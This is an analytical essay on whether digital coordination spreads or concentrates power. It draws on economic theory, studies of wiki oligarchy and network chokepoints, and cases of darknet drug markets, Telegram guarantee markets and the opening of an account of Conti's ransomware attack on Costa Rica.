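# Digital coordination and the concentration of power: anonymous networks, states, companies and AI

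## Power, coordination costs and anonymity

Digital coordination is joint action by people who use communication networks to find one another, agree on a plan, divide the work and pay for it, often without meeting and sometimes without learning each other's names. It has let small groups run an international market in illegal drugs, hold a government's computers to ransom and gather a crowd large enough to influence who leads a country, all of which once took a state or a large firm. States and large companies use the same networks, with more money and legal backing. Scholars have argued since the 1990s over whether digital coordination spreads power or concentrates it. AI has intensified this debate because software that carries out long tasks by itself reduces the number of people an organiser needs.

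### Two kinds of power and two claims about it

Power is the ability to change what happens to other people, even against their resistance, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. The power to disrupt is the ability to damage or halt something, such as a factory or a hospital's records. The power to govern is the ability to make decisions that others follow, and to keep those decisions in force. A disrupter needs to succeed only once and can choose which weak point to attack, while whoever governs has to keep collecting money, settling disputes and securing obedience, including from people who would rather not comply. Rothkopf (2015), in *The Paradox of Power in the Network Age*, expected the internet to strengthen both kinds of power, but unevenly. Actors with large resources would gain power to dominate, while those on the fringes would mainly gain power to disrupt. This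 prediction is a commentator's judgement and isn't based on measurement, but it is definite enough to test against actual cases.

Writers on the subject often confuse the claim that small groups can do more than they used to with the claim that power is more concentrated, meaning that fewer people now control a larger share of the decisions that matter. Capability and concentration can each rise without the other, because concentration is a share of control rather than an amount of capability.

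The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure market concentration, can illustrate the difference between groups becoming more capable and power becoming more concentrated. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply chains, explains that an index of 2,500 is the concentration of four equal firms and an index of 10,000 is a single firm. If ten groups each make a tenth of the decisions in some field, the index is 1,000, and it stays at 1,000 if every group becomes twice as capable. If one group grows until it makes 55 per cent of the decisions and the other nine make 5 per cent each, the index rises to 3,250, about what three equal groups would give, even if all nine smaller groups can do more than before. The example is only illustrative, because nobody can count decisions the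 way a regulator counts sales.

The same technology can also have opposite effects in different settings. Sassen's *Interactions of the technical and the social* compares electronic financial markets with networks of local activists. Both rely on decentralised access, simultaneous exchange and interconnection. These properties widened participation among activists, since even poor local organisations could join a cross-border network. In finance they eventually led to more control and concentration, although millions of investors worldwide made their own decisions. Sassen attributes the difference to the purposes and institutions that surround the technology. She suspects that activist networks may become concentrated too, with a few organisations taking most of the visibility and money.

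### What it costs to act together

Coordination cost is what it takes to find partners, agree with them, divide the work, check it and pay for it. The idea goes back to *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which the economist Ronald Coase asked why anyone works for a boss if prices guide production. Inside a company, a worker changes departments because someone orders it, not because prices have changed. Coase answered that using the market has costs. Buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and they cannot specify far in advance what they will want. A firm replaces this series of contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay.

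Directing work inside a firm also has costs, which keep firms from taking over the whole economy. As a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes and each further task becomes more expensive to supervise. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or in another firm.

Cheaper communication, including over digital networks, lowers both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm. Coase observed that the telephone and the telegraph tend to enlarge firms because they make distant work easier to direct. He added in a footnote that if the telephone cut market costs more than organising costs, it would make firms smaller. For example, if a task costs 10 to arrange on the market and 8 to organise in-house, the firm does it in-house. If a new tool lowers those costs to 4 and 6, the firm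 buys the task from outsiders. If it lowers them to 9 and 3, the firm keeps the task and probably takes on others. Better communication therefore does not always favour smaller firms. The same ambiguity appears in economic models of AI agents and firm size.

After Coase explained why organisations exist, the economist Mancur Olson explained why so many never form. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) considers goods that benefit every member of a group, whether or not that member helped to win them, such as a tariff or a cleaner river. Each member does best if the others do the work. Somebody will provide the good alone only if their share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. This is often the case in a small group with one or two large beneficiaries. When the gain is spread over many thousands, no single share comes near the cost, and the group stays unorganised however much its members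 would gain together. This is why a handful of producers can out-lobby millions of consumers. On Olson's account, large groups that do organise usually compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders cannot get, such as insurance.

In an invented example, a thousand people would each gain 1,000 from a joint action that costs 5,000 to organise. That is only 5 a head, yet nobody acts alone, because a lone organiser would spend 5,000 to gain 1,000. Six people could split the bill and each come out about 167 ahead, but they would first have to find one another, trust one another to pay, and give up the hope that six others will do it instead. If the cost falls to 500, any one of the thousand can pay the whole bill and still end up 500 better off, so any one of them will act if nobody else does.

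The change comes at a threshold. A fall from 5,000 to 1,100 is not enough to make acting worthwhile for a lone organiser, but a further fall to 900 is. A small improvement in tools may therefore have a sudden effect after large improvements had none. The calculation leaves out losses to outsiders, so it applies equally to a petition and an extortion scheme. Lower coordination costs make it easier for a group to act, but they also make it easier for one member who can fund the whole action to act in the group's name without asking the other 999 what they want.

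Coordination requires communication as well as willingness. Each of *n* people can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and since that counts every pair twice, the number of possible links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Eight people have 28 possible links, a hundred have 4,950, and a thousand have 499,500. A shared channel, such as a mailing list or a chat server, replaces these with one connection per member, so a hundred people need a hundred connections.

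Connecting a hundred people through a central server takes 100 links instead of the 4,950 needed to connect every pair, but it does not remove the work of reading. If each person posts one message a day, each has 99 messages from others to read, or 9,900 readings across the group. Large channels therefore acquire moderators, pinned notices and other ways for a few members to decide what the rest see. The group also depends on whoever runs the server, because every link connects to it.

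### What networks made cheaper, and what anonymity changes

Finding people was perhaps the first part of coordination to become easier. An organiser who once needed an address book can now post a request where interested strangers will see it. Messaging followed, at a price that barely changes with distance. Payment took longer. Cryptocurrencies let people who share no bank or country pay each other, though most of them must still turn the proceeds into ordinary money somewhere. Checking work became easier where the work is digital. *Digital organising* (Bohn, Gümüsay and colleagues, 2023) describes open projects whose participants break tasks into small parts, work on them in parallel and then recombine them, so that each piece is small enough for others to inspect. Ratings turned reputation, which used to travel by word of mouth among acquaintances, into a record that any newcomer can read.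 Buyers on online drug markets read these ratings before they send money to a seller they will never meet.

The same tools also tighten control. Bohn and colleagues point out that platforms can have few layers of management because software has taken over managers' job of assigning and evaluating work, and a small number of people decide how that software runs. Freelancers on such platforms often know little about the rules used to rank them. Data collection centralises decisions while connection decentralises them, and both can happen in one organisation. The article is conceptual and does not estimate which effect is larger.

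Anonymity also lowers the expected cost of taking part, because it protects people from reprisal. For a dissident or a drug dealer, expected punishment is often the largest cost. Suppose the organiser in the earlier example, who faces a cost of 500 for a gain of 1,000, also faces a one-in-ten chance of a penalty worth 20,000. The expected cost rises to 2,500, so the organiser does not act. If concealment cuts the chance of the penalty to one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to 700 and the organiser goes ahead.

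Anonymity removes most of the mechanisms that let strangers rely on each other. A buyer cannot sue a seller whose name nobody knows, and anonymous partners cannot threaten to report one another to the police. An anonymous contributor can hardly borrow against future earnings, claim recognition for their work or use it to run for office. Counting people is also difficult because one person may hold many accounts. Polls on chat servers, such as the one Nepali protesters held on Discord in 2025 to pick a prime minister, therefore count accounts rather than people.

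Many groups settle for pseudonyms instead of strict anonymity, which has no lasting name. A pseudonym can earn a reputation without revealing the person behind it. Betrayal would destroy that reputation, so the holder has reason to behave as long as the name's future earnings are worth more than the gain from one betrayal. Trust can therefore collapse when the holder plans to retire. A pseudonym becomes more valuable the longer it lasts, but it also leaves more traces for an investigator to connect. Anonymity therefore probably suits disruption better than government. An attack doesn't depend on anyone's continuing trust, whereas people who must live under a decision usually want to know who made it and how to get it changed.

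### Production without firms, conflict without commanders

Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, offered the most hopeful reading of easier coordination. In "Coase's Penguin" (2002), he added a third way of organising work to Coase's market and firm. He called it commons-based peer production, which *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) summarises as the distributed creation of freely accessible information resources from many people's contributions. Wikipedia and Linux are the standard examples. Nobody orders contributors to do a task, and most are unpaid. Benkler argued that people know their own abilities and interests better than a manager does, so letting them choose their tasks can work better than paying them or giving them orders. This works when a job splits into independent modules, some small enough for a casual volunteer, and when combining them takes little effort. An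 encyclopedia meets those conditions, but a power station and most of what governments do don't.

Others extended the argument well beyond software. In *The limits of peer production*, Kreiss, Finn and Turner describe a "powerful consensus" among scholars that digital production was democratising culture and challenging the concentrated power of bureaucracies. They draw on Weber to question this view.

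John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt had meanwhile applied similar thinking to conflict. In *The Advent of Netwar*, a 1996 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, they used "netwar" for struggles short of conventional war in which the parties organise as networks, often without a headquarters or a single leader. They distinguished chains, in which messages pass along a line; stars, in which members communicate through a hub; and all-channel networks, in which everyone can reach everyone else. An all-channel network is the hardest to destroy because no single loss breaks it, but it is also the hardest to maintain because *n* members need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Cheap messaging made it practical for larger groups. Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought that hierarchies would struggle against such opponents and would have to learn to work as networks themselves. In *Weaponised interdependence*,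 Farrell and Newman (2019) class this work as part of an early literature on leaderless networks that is "primarily descriptive". That literature catalogued the new forms but offered less explanation of when they win. It also largely assumed that groups without official leaders have no leaders, which there are good reasons to doubt.

### Elites inside the network

Jo Freeman, an activist in the American women's liberation movement, set out those reasons long before the web existed. The movement had embraced groups with no leaders and no formal structure. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) called this a natural reaction against an over-structured society, but said it had hardened into dogma. Her central argument, excerpted by the P2P Foundation, is that any group that stays together for any length of time "will inevitably structure itself in some fashion". If it has no written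 rules, the structure consists of friendships. Friends talk between meetings, arrive with their minds made up and listen to each other more than to newcomers, so they can end up in charge without conspiring. Members outside the circle cannot vote its leaders out, because officially there are none. Freeman proposed acknowledging the hierarchy and putting it under democratic control. Anarchist critics replied that organisations with formal structures fare no better.

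Freeman wrote from experience of one movement, while Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used data on thousands of groups to test the "iron law of oligarchy". The sociologist Robert Michels formulated this law after watching democratic parties in the early twentieth century. He held that as a voluntary organisation grows, a few leaders come to monopolise authority, develop interests of their own and steer the organisation to serve those interests.

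Shaw and Hill obtained the full editing histories, up to April 2010, of 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Most were tiny, with a median of six contributors. They kept the one per cent with the most contributors and dropped those with corrupted data, which left 683. They divided each history into weeks, 146,858 in all, and examined three things as the number of registered contributors grew: whether the wiki appointed a new administrator (a user who can delete pages and block people), how often administrators edited the pages where the community makes its rules, and how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors. The last measure covered only contributors with a record of accepted edits, which largely excluded vandalism and spam.

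The wikis moved towards oligarchy on all three measures. An increase in contributors by a factor of about 2.7 (one logarithmic unit) was associated with 19% lower odds of appointing a new administrator, with the wiki's age, activity and existing number of administrators held constant. By the same coefficient, growth from 100 contributors to 1,000 would lower the odds by roughly 38%. On Seattle Wiki, one of the sites in the sample, contributors kept arriving until 2010, but no new administrator joined after late 2005. The other two effects were statistically clear but small, amounting to fractions of an edit per week for a typical wiki. Shaw and Hill concede that members might not feel such a change as a stark shift into oligarchy.

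The finding about administrators is more telling because wiki software sets no limit on their number and appointing another requires no resources, so coordination costs can't explain why the group stayed small. Ordinary members might still share in governing without holding the title, so Shaw and Hill also counted everyone who edited the rule-making pages. That number fell slightly as membership grew, once they controlled for the amount of activity on those pages.

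The evidence is mixed. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifying facts evolved and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. This finding and Shaw and Hill's may both be right, because Konieczny closely studied one policy on one very large site, while Shaw and Hill averaged over hundreds of smaller ones, many of them about video games and television. Shaw and Hill also note that some wikis in their sample look robustly democratic. Contributors lose little by leaving a wiki, and the free licence lets them take copies of the content with them, so an entrenched administrator who controls the site has rather little power over them. Informal leaders can do much more to members who have money locked in or fear for their safety.

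### Hubs around the network

A group can share authority among its members and still depend on someone outside it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman built a theory of state power on that kind of dependence. They describe a network as a set of nodes, which may be people, banks or computers, connected by ties. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. In many large networks, a few nodes have a very high degree and most have a very low one.

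Farrell and Newman give several reasons why hubs form even when nobody plans them. Newcomers are somewhat more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A service becomes more valuable to each user as others join it. Central nodes receive more information and learn faster, which attracts further partners. Once a hub exists, moving away from it is a collective action problem of the kind Olson described. For example, a Facebook user who prefers a rival gains little by switching unless everyone else switches too.

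A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe all the others. The state can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a service or input that many depend on and few control, so those few can deny access to it. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, many of the penalties it reimposed fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in America. The penalties mattered because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions.

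A state's power over a network depends on where the hubs are and on what its own laws allow it to order them to do. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging, where the hub is the SWIFT network that banks use to arrange transfers, with internet communications. In finance, the United States and its allies, as long as they agree, have the legal means both to watch the network (the panopticon effect) and to cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). On the internet, the United States has only the panopticon effect. It can oblige the hub companies to hand over information, but it lacks domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of another state.

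Farrell and Newman argue that key economic networks have converged on hub-and-spoke forms, whereas the liberal international relations theorists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected several hubs to exist side by side and imbalances to shrink as gaps in the network filled in. Farrell and Newman's two detailed cases, chosen for their importance to security, make the mechanism plausible but do not establish how common it is. The two also exempt some trade, such as trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. The practical question is therefore whether the hub has a workable substitute, and how much slower, more expensive or riskier that substitute would be.

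They write about states that coerce other states, but the same mechanism also affects small groups. Strangers who coordinate easily rely on companies for chat servers, exchanges to get paid through and computers to rent, and each of these companies is subject to some government. A group can avoid the large providers, but it then loses some of the ease of coordination that made the group possible.

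### Five questions for comparing cases

Easy coordination, informal elites and outside hubs can all be present in one case and have opposing effects. How much each matters is an empirical question. Five questions help identify the relevant facts, whether the case is a drug market or a company that builds AI.

1. Which costs fell? Search, payment and trust are separate obstacles, and a tool that removes one may leave the others where they were.
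2. Who ruled inside? The answer lies with whoever could admit and expel members, hold the money or change the rules, whatever the group called itself.
3. What did the network still depend on? Servers, banks, chips and the tolerance of a host government are all candidates, and the test for each is how easily the group could have replaced it.
4. How did states and firms answer? They might arrest people, seize or sanction a hub, copy the group's methods, negotiate with it or do nothing.
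5. How long did the power last? Disruption can be over in a day and still do lasting harm, whereas a claim to govern has to survive the first serious disagreement among the people who are supposed to obey.

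## Online drug markets: how strangers trade without courts

People who sell illegal drugs to strangers cannot enforce a contract, and the buyer may be a thief or a police officer. Offline dealers mostly cope by selling to people they know or by working under a crime syndicate that can punish cheats. In January 2011, Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road, a website where strangers could trade drugs by post. When the FBI shut it down in October 2013, it carried nearly 13,000 listings for controlled substances, and more than 100,000 users had traded over $200 million worth of drugs and other illegal goods, according to the DEA's *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). Prosecutors linked at least six fatal overdoses to drugs sold there.

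*The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) mentions two drug sites that preceded Silk Road. They did little to hide anyone's identity and took payment through services such as PayPal. Ulbricht's advance was to combine existing tools, and dozens of later sites copied the combination.

### Substitutes for courts, banks and brand names

Silk Road ran on Tor, a network that encrypts internet traffic in layers and passes it through a series of relays, so that outsiders cannot easily find the site's server or its visitors. Buyers paid in Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency, rather than through a bank, which might have refused or reported the payment. Bitcoin was less secret than many users assumed, because every transaction appears in a public ledger. The ledger omits the owners' names, but analysts can often work out which entries belong to the same user.

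Escrow partly took the place of a court. The buyer paid the market, which released the money to the seller once the buyer confirmed that the parcel had arrived. Agora, a large successor to Silk Road, paid the seller after several weeks if the buyer did nothing, and its staff mediated if the buyer complained (Janetos and Tilly, *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, 2017). Sellers also paid around $500 to open an account, which made throwaway identities a little more expensive.

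Buyers' reviews took the place of brand names. Bhaskar and his co-authors collected data on more than 1.5 million online drug sales and found that only a small proportion received bad ratings. Sellers who got them lost sales and tended to leave the market. A study of a similar market by Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, which the Dutch crime research institute NSCR summarises, found that sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster. But ratings are imperfect evidence, because dishonest sellers can open false accounts and praise themselves. *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (2023) adds that a clean record doesn't rule out a later fraud.

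A rating is also tied to the website that displays it. Sellers used a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one secret, to carry their pseudonyms to other sites. Only the holder of the secret key can produce signatures that can be verified with the public key. A seller who has published the public key on one site can therefore sign a message on another, and old customers can check that the same person is behind both accounts without learning that person's legal name.

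### When cheating pays

This works only if a seller's reputation is worth more than what the seller could steal. Suppose a seller earns 10,000 a month and could at any time take 20,000 from customers and disappear. If the chance of staying in business from one month to the next is 0.9, the seller can expect to earn 9,000 next month, 8,100 the month after, and so on, for a total of 10,000 × 0.9/0.1 = 90,000. Staying honest is then worth much more than cheating. If the chance is 0.5, expected future earnings are only 10,000 × 0.5/0.5 = 10,000, and the seller gains more by cheating. The two options are worth the same when the chance is two in three.

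Closures can destroy trust even among sellers the police never act against, because a seller who expects the site to vanish soon has few future sales to protect. If buyers realize this and order less, honest sellers earn less and have even less reason to stay honest.

Suppose the seller has a 0.9 chance of staying free and in business through the month, and the market has a separate 0.6 chance of staying open. If the seller's reputation is lost when the market closes, the combined chance is 0.54, the future is worth about 11,700, and the seller should take the 20,000. If the reputation survives every closure, closures hardly matter and honesty is worth 90,000 again. If it survives half of all closures, the chance is 0.72 and the future is worth about 25,700, which is still enough to keep the seller honest.

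In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, then the largest market, disappeared with their users' money. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) used public keys to follow Evolution's sellers to Agora, where they had to start again with no rating. Their prices fell by up to 9% on average. The drop was largest after seven to nine weeks and disappeared after 12 or 13, about as long as a newcomer needs to build a high rating. It cost the average seller about $4,800 in revenue. The paper also calculates that an established, reliable seller took in $1,650 a week more than the same seller would have with a beginner's rating. Simpler regressions on the same data showed little or no effect of ratings on prices, as in several other studies, so these estimates depend heavily on treating Evolution's collapse as a natural experiment.

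The sellers' prices fell even though they could prove who they were, so they carried over only part of their reputation. The invented example assumes that a cheat loses all future income, but a cheat can come back under a new name. Doing so means giving up the old key along with the rating, so starting over probably costs more than $4,800, but it may cost far less than a whole career is worth. Reviews alone are therefore better at preventing small thefts than large ones. Escrow makes up for much of this weakness because the seller doesn't get the money until the goods arrive, but it leaves the administrators holding a large amount of other people's money.

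### The people who held the money

Ulbricht, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, "controlled and oversaw every aspect of Silk Road", in the DEA's words. He employed administrators and programmers and collected more than $13 million in commissions. He tried to arrange six murders to protect the business and its users' anonymity, though there is no evidence that anyone carried them out. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

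Users had no vote on any of this and no board to appeal to, and the administrators could take users' money at any time. Bhaskar and colleagues call this "platform moral hazard". Escrow makes it harder for sellers to steal from buyers, but it allows the platform's owners to steal from both.

Administrators have a stronger incentive to cheat than sellers do. Suppose, in another invented example, that a market handles sales of 10 million a month, charges a 5% commission and holds each payment for half a month. Its administrators earn 500,000 a month and have 5 million in escrow at any moment, so stealing it would bring them as much as ten months of commission. Staying honest earns them more only if their chance of lasting another month is above ten in eleven, or about 91%, compared with 67% for the seller in the earlier example.

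Sheep Marketplace shows how quickly the temptation to steal users' money can grow. After Silk Road closed, its users moved to Sheep, where drug listings rose from 4,358 on 17 October 2013 to 8,457 on 30 October. The owners then vanished with the money. Estimates of the amount taken range from $6 million to $100 million for Sheep, and from $12 million to $34 million for Evolution. Black Market Reloaded also took in Silk Road's traders and closed at about the same time because it couldn't handle the traffic, but its operator announced the closure and gave users time to withdraw their funds. Agora's administrators also returned users' money when they closed it in 2015. This is hard to explain by self-interest alone, unless they expected to use their reputation again or feared angry customers.

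Multi-signature escrow could have stopped administrators from taking funds on their own, because two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) have to approve any release. According to Bhaskar and his colleagues, hardly anyone used it, possibly because it made each purchase more trouble. Most traders therefore remained exposed to theft by the administrators. The study that NSCR summarises casts doubt on the idea that social order depends on surrounding institutions, but these markets did have institutions, with rules, fees and judges. Traders could hold the people in charge to account only by leaving.

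### What traders did after the police came

The sociologist Isak Ladegaard studied how traders left and where they went. *Open Secrecy* (Ladegaard 2020) uses data from 2013 to 2017, covering nearly a million transactions from three markets, three million messages from eight discussion forums, and visitor figures for two independent websites. Ladegaard read forum threads from before and after the FBI closed Silk Road to see how people proved who they were. He also counted how often they signed messages cryptographically, and used a statistical model to forecast how often they would have done so without the closure.

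Signing messages had been possible since the 1990s, but few traders did it while Silk Road was open. In a 2011 thread about impostors, two people suggested signing, while others thought it was enough to send the person a private message on the market site. Silk Road's founder offered to deal with impostors himself, but he could no longer do so once the site went down. In the first week afterwards, users of Silk Road's forum, which was still online, signed about 104 messages a day, compared with a forecast of 8. On the forum of BlackMarket, then the only established rival, users signed 30 a day, compared with a forecast of 0.2.

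Silk Road 2 opened 34 days after the original closed. Its administrators offered free accounts to sellers who signed with the same key they had posted on the old market's forum, and verified at least 138 of them in public threads. One of them, Technohippy, had lost the forum username to someone else and had to deny rumours of an arrest. Customers were already welcoming the seller back when a staff member posted a message that only the holder of Technohippy's secret key could read. The seller decrypted it, and the staff member confirmed the seller's identity to the forum. Technohippy went on to earn at least $757,000 across three markets.

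Traders also needed to know which markets were open and honest. Independent websites and forums, which Ladegaard calls information hubs, published lists and warnings. He coined the term "open secrecy" for the resulting arrangement, in which people hid their legal identities but discussed, rated and advertised illegal business in public.

FBI and European police closed Silk Road 2 in November 2014. Ladegaard's chart shows that 388 of the 573 sellers active there in its last 19 days continued under the same name on Agora, Evolution or both. The count is somewhat uncertain, because his text puts the share who continued on two or more markets at about a quarter, while the chart implies nearly half. The 909 sellers with accounts on both Agora and Evolution made most of the sales, although 2,843 others used only one of the two. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin 2012), the first systematic measurement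 of Silk Road, estimated that its sellers took in about $1.2 million a month in 2012. After Silk Road 2 closed, sellers on Agora alone took in more than $10 million a month.

Ladegaard concludes that the police inadvertently made the market stronger. The surge in signing began on the day of the closure, which supports his view. His evidence on information hubs is more mixed. Visits to one hub, DeepDotWeb, roughly doubled in the week after Silk Road 2 closed, but the forecast was so uncertain that this increase fell well within its 95% range. Visits to another, DNStats, rose far beyond the range. Signing also increased after hacks and after Sheep's administrators fled, so the sudden loss of a market, whoever caused it, seems to have pushed traders to adopt portable identities. Ladegaard accepts that they might eventually have done so without the FBI.

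The trade is also only partly decentralised. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) traced Bitcoin payments by users of 31 markets between 2011 and 2019, a period with 24 closures. Twelve markets closed after thefts by their administrators, nine after police raids and three voluntarily. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, but about 66% of the users who moved in the first week went to the same market, usually the one that already had the most trade. Sellers had learned to spread themselves over several sites, but customers kept creating a new hub, much as Farrell and Newman would expect. Each new hub had administrators who held escrow money, so users who left one set of administrators came under the same kind of control by another.

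### Censorship evaders and the far right

Ladegaard's 2025 book *Open Secrecy*, which has the same title as the article, also applies the argument to software developers who help people get around internet censorship in China and to the American far right. These groups have very different aims, which makes them a useful test of whether the pattern extends beyond drugs.

The developers mostly volunteer, for practical reasons or out of interest. They have no escrow to steal and no monthly revenue to protect, so they have little financial reason either to cheat or to stay honest. Like the drug sellers, though, they work through encrypted channels, often under pseudonyms, and regroup when Chinese police shut down part of their work, Ladegaard says in an interview (HKU Bulletin, *The Thriving Dark Web*, 2025).

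The pressure on far-right groups came from companies. Google, Apple, Meta and other firms removed the groups' platforms, some of which then moved to the dark web, the part of the internet that requires software such as Tor. Serving millions of users made the move expensive, and the groups paid for it with cryptocurrency. They needed new hosting and funding more than a way for buyers and sellers to trust each other. The move probably also limited them more than it limits drug dealers, whose customers will install special software to find them, because a political movement wants to reach people who aren't looking for it.

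All three groups were therefore able to regroup under pressure, while portable customer ratings matter mainly in trade. Ladegaard says he chose the groups partly because they had managed to rebuild, so his sample cannot be used to estimate how common that ability is. An estimate would require a list of all the groups that police or platforms shut down and a count of how many returned.

### Guarantee markets on Telegram

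The largest illicit markets of the 2020s are much less secretive than Silk Road was. They operate in Chinese-language chat groups on Telegram, an ordinary messaging app, and mainly serve criminals who run online scams. Merchants sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money-laundering services. Some sell electrified shackles for controlling the trafficked workers whom scam compounds force to commit fraud. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, puts the number of people held in such compounds at about 300,000 in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence and security institute RUSI.

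These markets are called guarantee markets because each merchant leaves a deposit with the operator, who can use it to compensate customers. If the seller in the earlier example had left 20,000 with the operator, he would gain nothing by stealing 20,000, even with no prospect of trading next month. The customer still has to trust the operator to be honest, but no longer has to believe that the merchant expects to keep trading. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency issued by the company Tether and designed to hold the value of one dollar, so traders also avoid Bitcoin's price swings.

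Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family, opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion, more than a hundred times Robinson's total of $216 million for Silk Road. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer market's relative size, since laundered money passing through a merchant is not the same as a sale of drugs, and the figures come from firms that sell blockchain analysis.

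In May 2025 the US Treasury began proceedings to designate the Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern". Telegram then banned thousands of channels belonging to Huione's market, which announced that it was closing. Huione sent its merchants to Tudou Guarantee, a smaller market in which it had apparently bought a 30% stake in December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. TRM Labs found in *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* that transactions through Huione's payment business, which Tudou's merchants also used, rose by 50% after the ban and then settled about 10% above their earlier level.

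Tudou handled a further $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Its operators apparently did not steal the deposits. Cointelegraph's *Huione-Linked Illicit Crypto Escrow Tudou Guarantee Appears to Shut Down* cites an analytics firm's estimate that they refunded about $130 million to merchants. Unlike Evolution's anonymous administrators, the people behind Huione were publicly known and had other businesses, which may have made theft riskier for them. Being known also made them easier to arrest. In April 2026 the Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China, where the authorities call him a key figure in an alleged scam and trafficking empire run by another businessman, Chen Zhi.

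### Can anyone stop them?

The publisher of Ladegaard's book calls people who move between sites with verifiable identities "impossible to stop". In the HKU Bulletin interview, Ladegaard says more cautiously that the police seem to be in a fight they cannot win, because people in these underworlds are capable and outnumber those trying to stop them.

The claim is wrong for individuals and for single markets. Ulbricht gave himself away by revealing his name in an email. An FBI agent gained enough trust on Silk Road 2 to become an administrator, and a market that recruits its staff by pseudonym has no sure way to prevent that. Investigators can also use markets that are open to any customer, and US agents made more than 60 undercover purchases on Silk Road alone. Silk Road lasted 976 days, and no other market on a list of 88 that opened before 2016 had lasted as long.

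For the trade as a whole, the evidence favours Ladegaard's view, since volumes kept recovering for years. But committed users drove most of the recovery. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, the typical user who moved to a new market after a closure had traded about ten times as much as the typical user who did not, so closures do seem to deter casual customers. Total volume also began to fall at the end of 2018, though the payment data are not enough to establish why. Ladegaard himself called online sales a drop in the ocean of the drug trade, so they may have survived partly because states have put only modest effort into ending them.

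The guarantee markets are a harder test of the claim, because they depend on two companies that could shut them out. Telegram's ban hurt two of the markets. In 2025, activity fell by almost 100% on Huione's market and by more than 70% on Tudou, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. But a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, which Telegram banned at the same time, opened new channels, and its inflows nearly doubled by late 2025. Telegram left the new channels alone and, when asked why, said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around controls on moving money abroad.

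Xinbi's survival is therefore weak evidence that nobody can stop such a market, since the company best placed to do it chose not to. A sustained ban might push merchants to another app, and Xinbi was already expanding on alternative platforms in January 2026. But Xinbi would then have to bring half a million users with it and keep its access to USDT. Robinson argues in a RUSI commentary that governments should require Telegram to close these markets and Tether to freeze their funds. Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026. When Robinson wrote, the market was still handling $35 million a day, enough to match Silk Road's lifetime total about once a week.

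## Conti and Costa Rica: a ransomware gang against a government

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker then offers to sell the key needed to read them. In April 2022 a gang called Conti used it against the government of Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, and within a month the president had declared a national emergency. Unlike the drug markets, which survived by avoiding states, Conti attacked one openly and tried to dictate terms to it. The case is therefore a good test of whether the power to disrupt can grow into a greater kind of power.

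### How ransomware makes money

Attackers usually threaten both to withhold the decryption key and to publish data they copied before encrypting it. A victim with good backups can restore its files without paying, but backups don't prevent the attackers from publishing what they stole. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) counts about 80 groups that have created public leak sites since the first one appeared in 2019.

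Ransomware gangs typically divide the work between operators and affiliates. Operators write the software, run the leak site and handle the payments. Affiliates are outside partners who carry out attacks with a gang's tools for a share of the ransom. They may buy access to a victim's network from a specialist broker. A programmer and an intruder who lack each other's skills can therefore work together without either employing the other.

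Gray and colleagues examined 32 Bitcoin addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. In 17 cases, the money was split directly between two wallets in an exact ratio. Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%, which left 80% for the affiliate. LockBit, a rival gang, also promised its affiliates 80%, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025). The operators handle the payment, so the affiliate has to trust them to pass the money on, much as a drug seller trusts a market that holds payments in escrow.

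Victims also need some trust in the gang. Suppose an outage will cost a company 3 million and the gang wants 1 million for the key. Paying makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of getting a working key is better than one in three. A gang that has restored files before can therefore charge more, which gives it a reason to keep operating under the same name.

### A firm with a personnel department

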